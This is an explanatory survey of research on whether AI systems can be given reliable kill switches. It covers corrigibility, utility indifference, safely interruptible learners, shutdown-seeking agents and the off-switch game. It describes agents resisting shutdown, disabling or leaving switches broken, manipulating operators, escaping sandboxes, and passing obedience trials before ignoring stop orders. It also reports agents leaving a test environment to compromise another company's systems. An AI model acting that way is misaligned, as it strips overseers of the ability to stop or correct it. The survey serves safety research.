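# Research on whether advanced AI systems can be given a reliable kill switch

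## What a kill switch for an AI system has to do

A kill switch stops a machine quickly when it is doing harm or is about to. Refineries and chemical plants rely on kill switches that halt a process when instruments detect a hazardous condition. For an artificial intelligence (AI) system, the term covers any mechanism that lets authorised people stop it quickly, whether the mechanism acts on the model, its software, its chips or its power. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) describes possible stops at many such levels and notes that American policymakers have begun to propose making them compulsory. Industrial kill switches are a poor model for AI because an AI system often has no single location, and a capable one may be able to detect the switch and act against it.

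### What there is to stop

The core of a modern AI system is a file containing the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The model produces outputs only when a computer loads and runs the weights, a process called inference, usually on specialised chips in a data centre. A model that only answers questions needs little more, but one that takes actions also needs software that passes its outputs to tools such as a web browser, supplies passwords and other credentials, and feeds the results back in for the next step.

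Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, lists tools, credentials, cloud infrastructure and human users among the parts of an AI system, and warns that stopping it at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere. Revoking the credentials does not end the inference, and ending the inference may leave behind a program that the system started on someone else's server. Wiping every machine the operator owns does not affect a copy of the weights that someone else holds.

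Perez recounts two cases from the summer of 2026. On 12 June the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The models still existed, however, and one was back in service worldwide on 1 July. Also in July, about 700 agents belonging to OpenAI, a rival developer, left a test environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, but it could not turn off the agents. OpenAI, which could, traced the intrusion to its own agents four days later.

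Where an AI system runs matters more than how clever its kill switch is. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, a *Scientific American* article of September 2026, Hall quotes Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation on the easy case, a known system on known servers: "You literally unplug a cable." Vermeer thought doing the same on a global scale would be almost impossible.

### Agents, utility and training

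In this literature, an agent is an AI system that chooses actions over many steps to carry out a task. Theorists describe an agent's goals with a utility function, which gives each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. When the outcome is uncertain, they calculate expected utility by multiplying each outcome's utility by its probability and adding the results.

Suppose an agent's utility is the number of facts it discovers, with no value placed on its own survival. A full run yields 10 facts, but there is a 40 per cent chance that its operators will stop it halfway, with 5. If the agent leaves its off-switch alone, its expected utility is 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 10 = 8. If it could first disable the switch, taking the time it would need to find one fact, it would finish with 9 for certain. An agent that maximises expected utility would therefore disable the switch, and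 with these numbers it would do so whenever the chance of a stop exceeded one in five.

In a 2008 conference talk, which he published as a transcript (Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the standard argument for expecting a machine to calculate like this. An agent whose choices do not fit any utility function can waste resources. For example, an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will pay to travel in circles. Omohundro expected that systems able to improve themselves would find and remove such faults.

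Developers train today's leading models rather than writing a utility function into them. Training is large-scale, automated trial and error: a program scores the model's behaviour with a number, called the reward, and adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Utility describes what the trained agent acts as if it is pursuing, which may differ from what the trainers rewarded. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) models only agents that have finished training, with whatever preferences training left in them. He uses "want" and "know" as shorthand for acting like one wants or knows something, so his argument assumes nothing about inner experience.

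### Two questions in one phrase

People who ask for a kill switch usually mean that someone should be able to stop the system physically, by cutting the power, ending the inference or blocking the network. Whether the system will interfere with these methods is a separate question, which doesn't arise for most machines.

Thornley uses two examples to show when shutting down an AI system depends on what the system wants. MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, has no knowledge that people could shut it down and no way to prevent them, so whether it stops depends only on what people want. Robot, an imagined agent with a goal, knows that people could shut it down and can interfere with their ability to do so, perhaps by disabling its off-switch. Whether Robot stops therefore depends on what Robot wants as well as what people want, even if its physical switch is identical to MuZero's.

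In researchers' usage, an agent resists shutdown when it prevents or delays a stop that an authorised person has requested, or ignores the request, whatever its motive. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a reason to continue is not enough for resistance, because the system would also need an implemented policy of resisting and available actions that affect the interruption. For instance, the agent in the fact-finding example is left with its 8 if it has no option to disable the switch.

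Locks that stop a system from interfering with its kill switch can be enough if the system is weak. In *Corrigibility*, the paper that framed research on the subject, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) agree that programmers can easily make simple agents shut down at the press of a button. They worry about agents general enough to consider options the designers never listed, including influencing the people who hold the button as well as tampering with the button itself. Each lock closes off a known option, and the more capable the agent, the less likely it is that the designers' list is complete. Soares and colleagues thought it unwise to build "a system that wants to resist its creators but cannot", and wanted one in which the incentive to resist never arises.

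### Why almost any goal gives a reason to avoid shutdown

The idea of turning off a dangerous machine dates back at least to 1951, when Alan Turing spoke in a radio address of "turning off the power at strategic moments", as Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) note in *The Off-Switch Game*. More than half a century later, Omohundro argued that a chess robot would resist being turned off. Once off, it plays no more games, so it would assign very low utility to any action that lets this happen and would act strongly to prevent it. He called such tendencies drives, and held that they would be present unless designers explicitly counteracted them.

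Bostrom (2012) argued more generally in *The Superintelligent Will* that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate aims, including self-preservation, because these aims raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. If an agent's goal extends into the future and the agent could still advance it by being there, the agent has a reason to survive, even if it places no value on its own survival. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell's short version: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Russell and his co-authors were responding to people who thought a machine would resist shutdown only if someone programmed it to value its own existence.

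The argument has limits, some of which Bostrom notes himself. Software can copy itself, and he doubts that it would care much about any particular running copy as long as the goal was still being pursued. This is little help to whoever holds the switch, because such an agent might accept the shutdown of one server while its copies kept running on others. *How to Count AIs* (2026) adds that an agent's goals may refer to itself specifically, in which case a copy is a separate agent whose success has no value to the original. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that an agent may also have no reason to continue if its task is complete or another system can take over.

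A result from the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow looks more damaging to the case for expecting shutdown resistance. He asked how an agent with randomly selected desires would choose. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reports that he found biases towards preserving those desires and towards keeping later choices open, but none towards survival. It answers that the case doesn't depend on a general bias towards survival. If a goal needs an hour of work, stopping the agent after thirty minutes leaves the goal less fulfilled. That seems right, and most of the jobs people would give an agent take time.

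Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, questions a different step in the argument. Even if survival helps with nearly any single goal, an agent may have several goals, including respect for what people prefer, and survival can serve one of them without serving the whole set. To show that it serves the whole set, one has to specify the goals, how much each one counts, and how the agent balances them. Suppose the fact-finding agent also counts tampering with its switch as a loss of 3. Disabling the switch is then worth 9 − 3 = 6 and leaving it alone is worth 8, so the agent leaves it alone.

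Thorstad asks specifically whether agents would resist shutdown in situations where their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably final. Such a catastrophe would set back many goals, so the argument that agents would resist has to assume that they give no weight to human welfare, or that something else outweighs it. He finds neither assumption defended. He adds that an agent could prefer to carry on but also prefer to stop once someone asks it to, much as his dog would rather eat something it has found in the street but drops it when told to.

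Thornley had already considered training an agent to dislike tampering with its switch, and thought the method could give no real assurance. Trainers can penalise every kind of interference they think of, but the agent may learn either a general aversion or only a set of narrow ones, and nobody understands these systems well enough to tell which. The aversion may also be too weak. If the stakes in the example are ten times higher, a full run yields 100 facts and half a run yields 50. Leaving the switch alone is then worth 80, while disabling it is worth 96 after subtracting the same 1 and 3, so an aversion that was strong enough to stop the agent in training no longer is.

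Thorstad replies that agents need to be trained to have this one aversion only if they are otherwise disposed to cause catastrophes and ignore pleas to stop, and that imperfect obedience is far from such a disposition. He compares this to his dog, which is not fully obedient but will not eat him. It is hard to say who is right because the two sides have to prove different things. Thorstad asks whether the self-preservation argument proves that a catastrophic agent would be hard to stop, and it does not without premises about what the agent values. Someone who intends to rely on a kill switch needs proof that the agent's goals will, on balance, favour stopping in the situation where it matters, and Thornley argues that no one can yet provide that proof.

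### The requirements on the agent

Soares and colleagues gave the name corrigible to an agent that tolerates or assists correction from outside. They set four minimum requirements:

1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least reports the breakage.
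4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new systems.

The same paper separately lists five conditions that a utility function must meet for the smaller problem of a single shutdown button. Thornley's list has related origins but overlaps with this one less than might be expected. It has three conditions: the agent shuts down when someone presses the button, does not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues goals competently.

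| Requirement | Soares and colleagues: corrigibility | Soares and colleagues: shutdown button | Thornley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops when told | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does not prevent the request | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does not cause the request | No | Yes | Yes |
| Accepts alteration as well as shutdown | Yes | No | No |
| Avoids deceiving people generally | Yes | No | No |
| Repairs the switch or reports the fault | Yes | No | No |
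| Makes only successors that also stop | Yes | Yes | No |
| Otherwise does its job well | No | Yes | Yes |

The clause about causing a shutdown is meant to exclude an agent that gains from being off and therefore does harm until somebody presses the button. Thorstad drops the clause from his own definition because he sees nothing wrong with an agent that encourages people to stop it when its actions would end in catastrophe. Competence is on the list because if the only agents that shut down reliably are useless, developers may build agents that don't.

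None of the lists defines what counts as shutting down. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent halfway through constructing a building. If it drops control of the heavy machinery at once, it may endanger people nearby. If it has to dismantle its work first, parts of the agent must keep running for hours or days. The lists also don't specify who may give the order. Thornley assumes for simplicity that all people want the same things, but acknowledges that this is false. Perez regards the lack of rules about who may stop what, and on what evidence, as the central gap.

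Different lines of research address different requirements. Designs that make an agent indifferent to shutdown try to remove its reasons to prevent or cause a shutdown request. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) proposes agents that want to be shut down, which have no reason to prevent the request but may have one to cause it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also work on prevention, using agents that are unsure what people want. Thornley's later proposal, an agent with no preference between a shorter and a longer run, is meant to neither prevent nor cause the request while remaining useful. Experiments on existing models, including *ShutdownMod* (2026), test the most basic requirement, that the system stops when told. Chip permits and cut-offs for power or networks address whether people can physically stop the system, without constraining its goals. Government mandates cover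 who may order a stop and what a developer has to prove beforehand.

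## Changing the goal: agents indifferent to shutdown, and agents that want it

An agent that loses nothing when it is switched off has no reason to resist shutdown. Researchers have tried to design such agents by changing what the agent values. Some would compensate the agent for whatever it would lose in a shutdown, so that it is indifferent. Others would make it value obeying the switch above its task, or make shutdown its goal.

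### Compensation for shutdown

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined a guard ready to detonate explosives and destroy an AI at the first hint of betrayal. An AI that planned to betray people would first have to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the guard. If it valued its own destruction exactly as highly as a successful betrayal, it would skip that step, because a simpler plan has fewer ways to fail. The guard could then still destroy it. The method doesn't require anyone to understand the AI's goals, because it only adjusts the utility of outcomes in which the explosives go off to match, on average, the utility of those in which they don't.

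Armstrong wanted the trigger to depend on something the AI could not influence, such as a quantum measurement. Soares and colleagues applied the idea to a button that people press, which an agent may well be able to influence. In their model the agent acts once, sees whether anyone has pressed the button, and acts again. It has a normal utility function, U_N, for its task and a shutdown utility function, U_S, that rewards stopping. After a first action a, its utility is:

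- U_N, if nobody presses the button
- U_S + f(a), if somebody does, where f(a) = E[U_N | no press; a] − E[U_S | press; a]

Here E is the expected value given the condition after the bar. The term f(a) adds the value the agent would have expected from an uninterrupted run and subtracts the value it expected from a shutdown, so the agent expects the same value in both cases.

Suppose a task is worth 10 and a shutdown 0, there is a 20 per cent chance that someone will press the button, and disabling the button subtracts 1. For an ordinary agent, leaving the button alone is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 and disabling it is worth 10 − 1 = 9, so the agent disables it. The compensated agent receives f = 10 − 0 = 10 if someone presses the button. Leaving it alone is then worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (0 + 10) = 10, against 9 for disabling it, so the agent leaves it alone. By the time someone presses the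 button, the agent's earlier action has already fixed the compensation, so the agent can affect only U_S, which it maximises by stopping.

A fixed compensation of 10 would have worked equally well here, but only while the value of the task stayed the same. If that value rose to 50, the agent would expect 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 10 = 42 from leaving the button alone and 49 from disabling it, so it would disable it. If the value fell to 2, the agent would do better by getting someone to press the button. Soares and colleagues therefore recalculate the compensation for each action the agent considers.

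### The button that nobody repairs

The recalculation removes the agent's incentive to maintain the shutdown button. Suppose the button is broken, so that the agent would carry on running after a press, and repairing it would reduce the value of the task by 0.1. The designers have set U_S at −100 for failing to stop. If the agent makes the repair, the task and a compensated shutdown are each worth 9.9. If it doesn't, the task is worth 10, and the compensation for a press becomes 10 − (−100) = 110, so the outcome after a press is also worth −100 + 110 = 10. The agent therefore leaves the button broken. Raising the penalty to a million would make no difference, because the compensation would rise by the same amount.

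Soares and colleagues prove in general that the agent will not accept any loss, however small, to keep its ability to shut down. In their example, an agent writes the software for a construction site's heavy machinery and will not accept the slightest inconvenience to make the machines obey a shutdown command. The flat reward of 10 would have led the agent to repair its button, since 9.92 is better than −10. The mechanism that keeps the agent indifferent as its prospects change also removes its reason to maintain the button.

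Soares and colleagues found another fault by adding a coin toss. Heads is worth 10 to the agent and tails nothing, so watching the coin is worth 5 on average. But the agent could build an arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the agent would get 10 if the button isn't pressed, and the compensation would give it 10 if it is. The agent therefore builds the arm. An agent that couldn't reach its own button might instead commit itself to doing damage after any bad luck, so that its operators would press the button.

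*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) describes a partial fix called causal indifference, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. The agent plans for a world where people press the button and a world where they don't, and gives each a fixed weight that its actions cannot change. With a weight of 20 per cent on pressing and 80 per cent on not pressing, leaving the button broken is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−100) = −12, while repairing it is worth 0.8 × 9.9 + 0.2 × 0 = 7.92, so the agent repairs it. The agent also gains nothing by talking its operators out of pressing, because the weights stay the same. Nor does it gain by building the arm, because the coin is still fair in the world where nobody presses.

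*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) applies related methods to a robot at a concert. The robot gives wristbands to adults at the door and later earns a reward for serving drinks to anyone who wears one, so it gives wristbands to everybody. A human checks one guest in a hundred at random. If the reward for drinks depends only on the checked guests and their real ages, the robot gains nothing by handing out extra wristbands, so it gives wristbands and drinks only to guests it believes to be adults. Like the wristband, a shutdown request should guide the agent's behaviour without becoming something the agent tries to bring about.

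Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, proposes another way to make an agent protect its switch. He adds a safety layer that gives the agent an incentive to protect the layer's key parts, and proves that the layer works in a large set of "non-hostile universes". In a hostile universe, outside forces may be strong enough to break the layer.

Even an agent that maintains its switch and doesn't care whether anyone uses it may leave its operators badly informed. Carey and Everitt give the example of a chatbot trained to keep people talking. Indifference removes its reason to deceive users to avoid a shutdown, but gives it no reason to tell them what it is doing. Their proof that causal indifference is safe therefore has to assume that the human is vigilant, meaning that they ask for a shutdown whenever carrying on would be worse than stopping. It also has to assume that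 people can stop the agent without coming to harm, because they might never ask an agent to shut down if it had made itself indispensable.

### What a learning agent learns from interruptions

Designers who write an agent's utility function can add a compensation term to it. In reinforcement learning, the agent instead learns its behaviour from rewards, and every shutdown during training may also affect what it learns. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that receives a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a human shuts the robot down and carries it in. The robot learns that going outside earns less reward on average and stays indoors, even though nobody intended this.

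Their remedy first treats an interruption as a temporary replacement of the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, rather than as an event in its environment. The agent may still learn the wrong lesson, depending on how it updates its estimates of future reward. Two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, estimate how much reward each action will eventually bring in each situation. After every step, they revise the estimate using the reward just received plus the estimated value of the next action. Q-learning uses the best next action available, whereas Sarsa uses the action the agent actually takes next. If an interruption forces a poor action on the agent, Sarsa lowers its estimates for the actions that led up to it, while Q-learning does not.

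Orseau and Armstrong show the effect with two locations. In the first, the agent can earn 0.9 at every step and nobody interrupts it. Moving to the second earns 1, as does each step there, but interruptions there force the agent to take an action that earns nothing. Each reward counts half as much as the one before. Without interruptions, moving is worth 2 and staying is worth 1.8. If interruptions happen at least half the time, moving is worth less than 1.75, so an agent that learns from what actually happened to it will stay where nobody can interrupt it. Q-learning eventually learns the value of 2 and moves. Sarsa can be made to do the same with a small change, which is to update its estimates using the action it would have chosen for itself.

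The proofs for these algorithms assume a finite world where the agent can reach any situation from any other and tries every action in every situation infinitely often. That much exploration is possible only if the button sometimes fails. Orseau and Armstrong raise the chance that a press works towards certainty as training goes on. One of their schedules sets the chance of failure at c/log t after t steps, where c is at most 1. With c = 1, about 7 per cent of presses would still do nothing after a million steps. A smaller c makes the button more dependable but slows the exploration the proof relies on.

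Orseau and Armstrong also proved a weaker version of the result for an idealised agent that learns to do well in every deterministic environment a computer could simulate. They offered it as a counterexample to the view that a superintelligent agent must resist shutdown. No computer could run this agent, and the guarantee covers its long-run average behaviour, so it gives little assurance about any particular press of the button. Like the compensated agent, a safely interruptible agent acts as though nobody will ever interrupt it again, so it has no reason to prepare for a stop. Orseau and Armstrong left open how to build an agent that would make its work safe before a scheduled stop.

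Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extended the analysis to any case where something overrides an agent's chosen actions. They showed that an agent's response depends on its algorithm's objective. Earlier researchers had suspected that it depended on whether the algorithm learns from the policy it is following, as Sarsa does, or about a different one, as Q-learning does. Langlois and Everitt tested a "virtual" version of Sarsa, which learns from the action its policy would have chosen, and an "empirical" version, which learns from the action carried out. They also tested an evolution strategy, which varies whole policies and keeps those that earn the most reward. In one small grid game, the agent could disable an off-switch. In another, it could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves became random.

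| Algorithm | Disabled the off-switch | Drank the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | No |

The results held on average across 15 training runs, though virtual Sarsa became more likely to disable the switch near the end. Langlois and Everitt attributed this to unstable training. The algorithms that left the switch alone also drank the whisky, because an agent that ignores its operators' overrides ignores damage to its own control in the same way.

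The evolution strategy matters most for current systems because developers commonly train language models with methods from the same broad family, policy search, which adjusts behaviour directly instead of estimating the value of each action. Orseau and Armstrong had not known whether policy-search methods could easily be made safe. Langlois and Everitt prove that any method which only looks for the policy with the highest total reward will take interruptions into account. They did not test the specific methods that developers use on language models, but nothing in their results suggests that those methods are safe by default.

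### Ranking the switch above the task

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, argues that part of the trouble comes from putting everything into one reward. He proves that no single reward function can satisfy all five of Soares and colleagues' conditions for a shutdown button in every environment of a certain kind. In these environments the agent can switch itself off, can rewrite its own reward, and can reach outcomes that people consider catastrophic but the reward function scores as positive. His alternative gives the agent five separate scores, in order of priority:

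1. Deference: it waits for a human's approval before acting.
2. Switch access: it does not change the chance that a shutdown would succeed.
3. Truthfulness: everything it tells the human is true.
4. Low impact: it avoids actions that close off future options.
5. The task.

The agent multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. The weights are far enough apart that the lower priorities can never outweigh deference. Suppose the task can score anything from −10 to 10. Weights of 44, 30, 22, 21 and 1 then satisfy Nayebi's conditions in the simplest case. Waiting for approval scores 44 and acting without it scores −44, a difference of 88. Acting without approval could gain the agent at most 44 + 21 + 20 = 85 on truthfulness, low impact and the task combined, so it waits. The limit on the task score answers Thornley's worry that an aversion to tampering will be too weak once the stakes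 rise, because it also limits the stakes.

Nayebi studies a version of the off-switch game in which an assistant can act, wait for a human, or switch itself off. For a single decision, he proves that under the best policy the assistant always waits, leaves the switch working, tells the truth, and only then pursues the task. He also proves that the design benefits people on balance, provided that the human is vigilant and that switching the assistant off does no harm in itself. The proofs do not account for the burden of having a human approve every action.

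A real system would have to learn the five scores from data, so Nayebi also bounds the chance of failure when the learned scores are slightly wrong. With the weights above, keeping that bound at 1 per cent allows a combined error of only 0.006 in a total score that can reach 76. The bound also depends on the largest error in any possible situation, but testers can measure errors only in the situations they try. Designers could spread the weights further apart, but larger weights magnify the errors in the scores they multiply.

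The result for longer runs applies only to very short-sighted agents. It requires each safety margin to exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where M is the sum of the first four weights plus the largest weighted task score, and γ is how much the agent values each step relative to the one before. The narrowest margin is always smaller than the fourth weight, and M is always more than four times that weight, so the condition can hold only if γ is below one ninth. An agent that short-sighted has little reason to protect its future, and is a poor model of a system that works towards a goal for hours.

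In this proof, any new agents the system creates are safe because Nayebi assumes they inherit the same five values. Nayebi also shows that if someone tampers with an agent's values, no general procedure can determine whether it will ever misbehave. Such a procedure would also solve the halting problem, the question of whether an arbitrary program ever finishes, which is unsolvable. Checking a fixed number of steps is still feasible.

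### Agents that want to shut down

Goldstein and Robinson propose giving an AI a single final goal, its own shutdown, and making that goal hard to reach. In one example, the shutdown button is in a safe with a cryptographic lock, and the operators offer to open the safe once the AI has done enough useful work. If the AI has a 1 per cent chance of cracking the lock and a 90 per cent chance of earning access through work, it works. If it becomes good enough at hacking to crack the lock 99 per cent of the time, it opens the safe and shuts itself down, without anyone having to monitor its hacking ability.

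They see two further advantages in giving an AI the goal of shutting down. First, shutdown is easier to define than human flourishing, for instance as computing power falling below a threshold, and trainers can reward an AI each time it presses a button. Second, an AI that reaches this goal stops pursuing it. An AI told to make a thousand paperclips can never be certain that it has made them, so it may keep counting and making more, but one that has shut down cannot keep checking whether it succeeded.

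*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) develops the idea with an AI whose primary goal is to shut down and whose secondary goal is to help people. The AI runs inside two nested sandboxes, enclosures that restrict what a program can reach, with the shutdown button between them. The outer sandbox is as strong as its builders can make it, but the inner one is deliberately weak, so that any ability that would worry people should give the AI a quick way out. For example, visiting a certain public website could shut the AI down, so an AI that gained unrestricted web access would use it to visit that site. A less capable AI would do better to give up on escaping after a short attempt and pursue its secondary goal.

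Soares and colleagues' worry that an agent might do harm until somebody presses the button applies to agents that want to be shut down. Goldstein and Robinson reply that this is a fault in the AI's surroundings, which designers can correct. If an AI that should draw cute animals produces disturbing pictures to get itself turned off, its operators can turn it off and build the next version so that the AI gains less from misbehaving than from working. They might use a slow shutdown, which leaves a misbehaving AI on but with too little computing power to do anything. The reply is convincing for disturbing pictures, but it depends on the first offence being small enough to learn from, which is in doubt with a highly capable system.

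More alarmingly, the AI might disable people first so that nobody could interfere with its shutdown. Goldstein and Robinson answer that fighting humanity would put its goal at more risk than just trying to shut down, and that people who saw the fight coming could let the AI shut down. This answer holds as long as the AI can shut down quickly, but it does useful work only because people withhold that option. Goldstein and Robinson also mention an AI that regards all its copies as itself and tries to destroy the world to make sure they have all stopped, but they say only that the AI must not come to think this way.

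Conitzer takes the same dangers seriously and tries to make the harmless exit the easiest one. Designers would instruct the AI to shut down quickly and gracefully, preferably by leaving the inner enclosure and pressing the button. If the AI could manipulate the people it talks to, it should be able to use that ability to leave the inner enclosure too. Conitzer suggests that if it could manipulate someone dangerously, it could also persuade that person to visit the website. He concedes that designers may not get every such judgement right.

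A separate worry is that an AI might create other systems, to help with its assigned work or to confirm that it has really shut down, and that these would remain after it shut down. Goldstein and Robinson reply that an AI designing another AI faces the same risk of losing control that people do, so it would have reason to build safe ones, probably with shutdown goals of their own. This assumes that the AI cares what its successors do. If it cares only about its own shutdown, it has reason to make them safe only where they might interfere with that. Conitzer instead counts the ability to create further AIs among the dangers that must come with an easier way for the AI to shut itself down, so that it does so before it builds any.

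He sets out what a proof of safety would need:

1. For every dangerous level of ability, some lower level is enough to leave the inner enclosure.
2. Developers test an AI between those two levels before they try a more powerful one.
3. That AI leaves the enclosure and presses the button at once.
4. Developers then stop building more powerful AIs.

If all four conditions hold, nobody creates an AI with dangerous abilities. Conitzer presents the argument mainly to show how demanding the conditions are. The first requires people to foresee every dangerous ability, and the second rules out sudden jumps.

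The third condition depends on training. Goldstein and Robinson think a goal of shutdown is easier to instil than the precise balance that indifference requires, which seems plausible. They accept that an AI rewarded for pressing a button may come to value pressing the button itself, which would give it a reason to disconnect the button and keep pressing. Their proposal also does not help if an AI behaves well only during testing, or if its goals later change. Conitzer adds that a language model trained to complete every objective might delay shutdown until it had finished the secondary task. An AI that does have the goal of shutdown may also resist any attempt to remove that goal, so it would accept shutdown but not correction.

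The fourth condition concerns how people respond when an AI shuts itself down. Its developers lose a working product, and may strengthen the inner enclosure and restart the AI. Goldstein and Robinson suggest using shutdown-seeking AIs only during development and then deploying systems with other goals. This would keep the product useful but remove the tripwire from the systems the public uses. If developers did deploy a shutdown-seeking AI, people might depend on it for years before it found a way out. Conitzer would therefore prefer exits that an AI either finds immediately or never finds.

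## Agents that defer because they are unsure what people want

Compensated agents and shutdown-seeking agents both pursue goals that their designers wrote down, so an agent given a mistaken goal keeps pursuing it. Some researchers would instead have the agent satisfy a person's preferences without telling it what those preferences are. A request to shut down then gives the agent evidence about its goal, because the request suggests that the person would dislike what the agent is about to do. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues devised the off-switch game to work out when that evidence is enough to keep an agent from disabling its off switch.

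The game applies a framework called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL. A person and a machine both try to maximise the person's utility, but only the person knows what it is, and the machine has to infer it from her behaviour. Researchers also call models of this kind assistance games.

### The off-switch game

The agent is considering one action, whose utility to the person is U. It doesn't know U, but it has beliefs about how likely each value is. It moves first and has three options:

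- Act at once, bypassing the person, for instance by disabling the switch. This is worth U.
- Switch itself off. This is worth 0.
- Propose the action and wait. The person either lets it go ahead, which is worth U, or switches it off, which is worth 0.

Suppose the person always judges correctly, so she allows the action when U is positive and presses the switch when U is negative. Deferring to her then yields U or 0, whichever is larger. Before the agent knows her answer, deferring is worth E[max(U, 0)], acting is worth E[U] and switching off is worth 0. The larger of U and 0 is never less than either of them, so its average cannot be less than E[U] or 0. Deferring is therefore never worse than acting or switching off, and it is strictly better than both if the agent thinks U could be either positive or negative.

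For example, say the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching off is worth 0. Deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The gain of 4 over acting is the expected loss that the person prevents.

The agent gains from waiting only because the person's decision depends on U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast the person with a bolt of lightning, which could switch the agent off regardless of U. If lightning did so 40 per cent of the time, waiting would be worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, less than the 2 from acting. The agent would therefore protect its switch from lightning but let the person use it.

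People also make mistakes. If the person gives the wrong answer at a rate e, deferring is worth 0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e. This beats acting only while e is below 0.4, the probability that the agent would be wrong if it acted. The threshold equals that probability whenever the possible gain and loss are the same size. If the agent thinks the action is good with probability p, acting is worth 20p − 10 and deferring is worth 10(p − e), so deferring is better only while e is less than 1 − p, the agent's estimate of its own chance of being wrong if it acts.

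| Agent's confidence that the action is good | Acting | Deferring to a person who is never wrong | Error rate at which it stops deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

An agent that is certain of its own judgement gains nothing by deferring to a person, even an infallible one, and loses if that person ever makes a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think it is sometimes right for an agent not to defer. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool can judge quite well what it should do, and it would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch.

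They also study a person who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. She allows the action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β makes her choices more erratic. With β at 5, she would wrongly block an action worth 10 about 12 per cent of the time, and one worth 1 about 45 per cent. The agent still has a stronger reason to defer when it is less sure of U and when β is smaller. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any beliefs the agent might have and any pattern of human error, and finds that the agent's choice depends on five statistics.

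An agent made extremely unsure of what the person wants can't tell which action to propose, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the resulting loss grows with the number of actions it has to choose from. They advise designers to represent the agent's uncertainty accurately. But accurate uncertainty shrinks as the agent learns about the person, which moves it down the table towards the rows where a small error rate is enough to end its deference.

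The person in the game is also the agent's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with another source might disable its switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. Even without another source, an agent can sometimes serve a person better by acting on the preferences it infers than by following her literal instructions. This can happen when the person doesn't always choose what she prefers, a case studied in work by Smitha Milli, Hadfield-Menell and others that *The Veto Variable* cites.

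### A mistake in the agent's model of human values

In all these versions of the game, the possibilities that the agent considers include the truth. Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) drops that assumption. In his example, the agent chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and only the person knows which. So the risky action is worth 2 or −50. But in one agent out of ten, a programmer has made a sign error, and the agent calculates the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ, which is 2 or 54.

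The faulty agent prefers the risky action whatever θ is. It treats an order to stop as evidence about θ, and since no value of θ would change its preference, it ignores the order. The agent is faulty and θ = 1 in 5 per cent of cases, and each of these loses 50, an average loss of 2.5. Nobody can gain more than 2 in this game, so its expected value is negative whatever instructions the person gives. The agent is uncertain about what the person wants, but its error is in a part of its model that it never questions.

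Carey next supposes that programmers hard-code the agent to obey a shutdown order. The person asks for the safe action and presses the button if the agent starts on the risky one. Working agents then produce 1 and faulty ones 0, for an average of 0.9. This improvement disappears if the agent can avoid the situations in which the button works, because a faulty agent then has a reason to avoid them. A large reward for shutting down doesn't help, since the working agents would shut down as well. Compensating the agent for what it loses in a shutdown helps if avoiding the button would leave the agent slightly worse off, but fails if it would leave the agent slightly better off.

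Carey also considers a check that Milli and colleagues proposed, in which the agent obeys every order for a trial period and tests whether its model of the person predicts those orders. If it doesn't, the agent obeys permanently. Carey's counterexample is an agent whose model treats two different actions as the same. The person orders the better action every time, the agent scores its predictions as perfect, and after the trial it always takes the worse one. If the better action is shutting down, the agent passes the test and then never shuts down when told.

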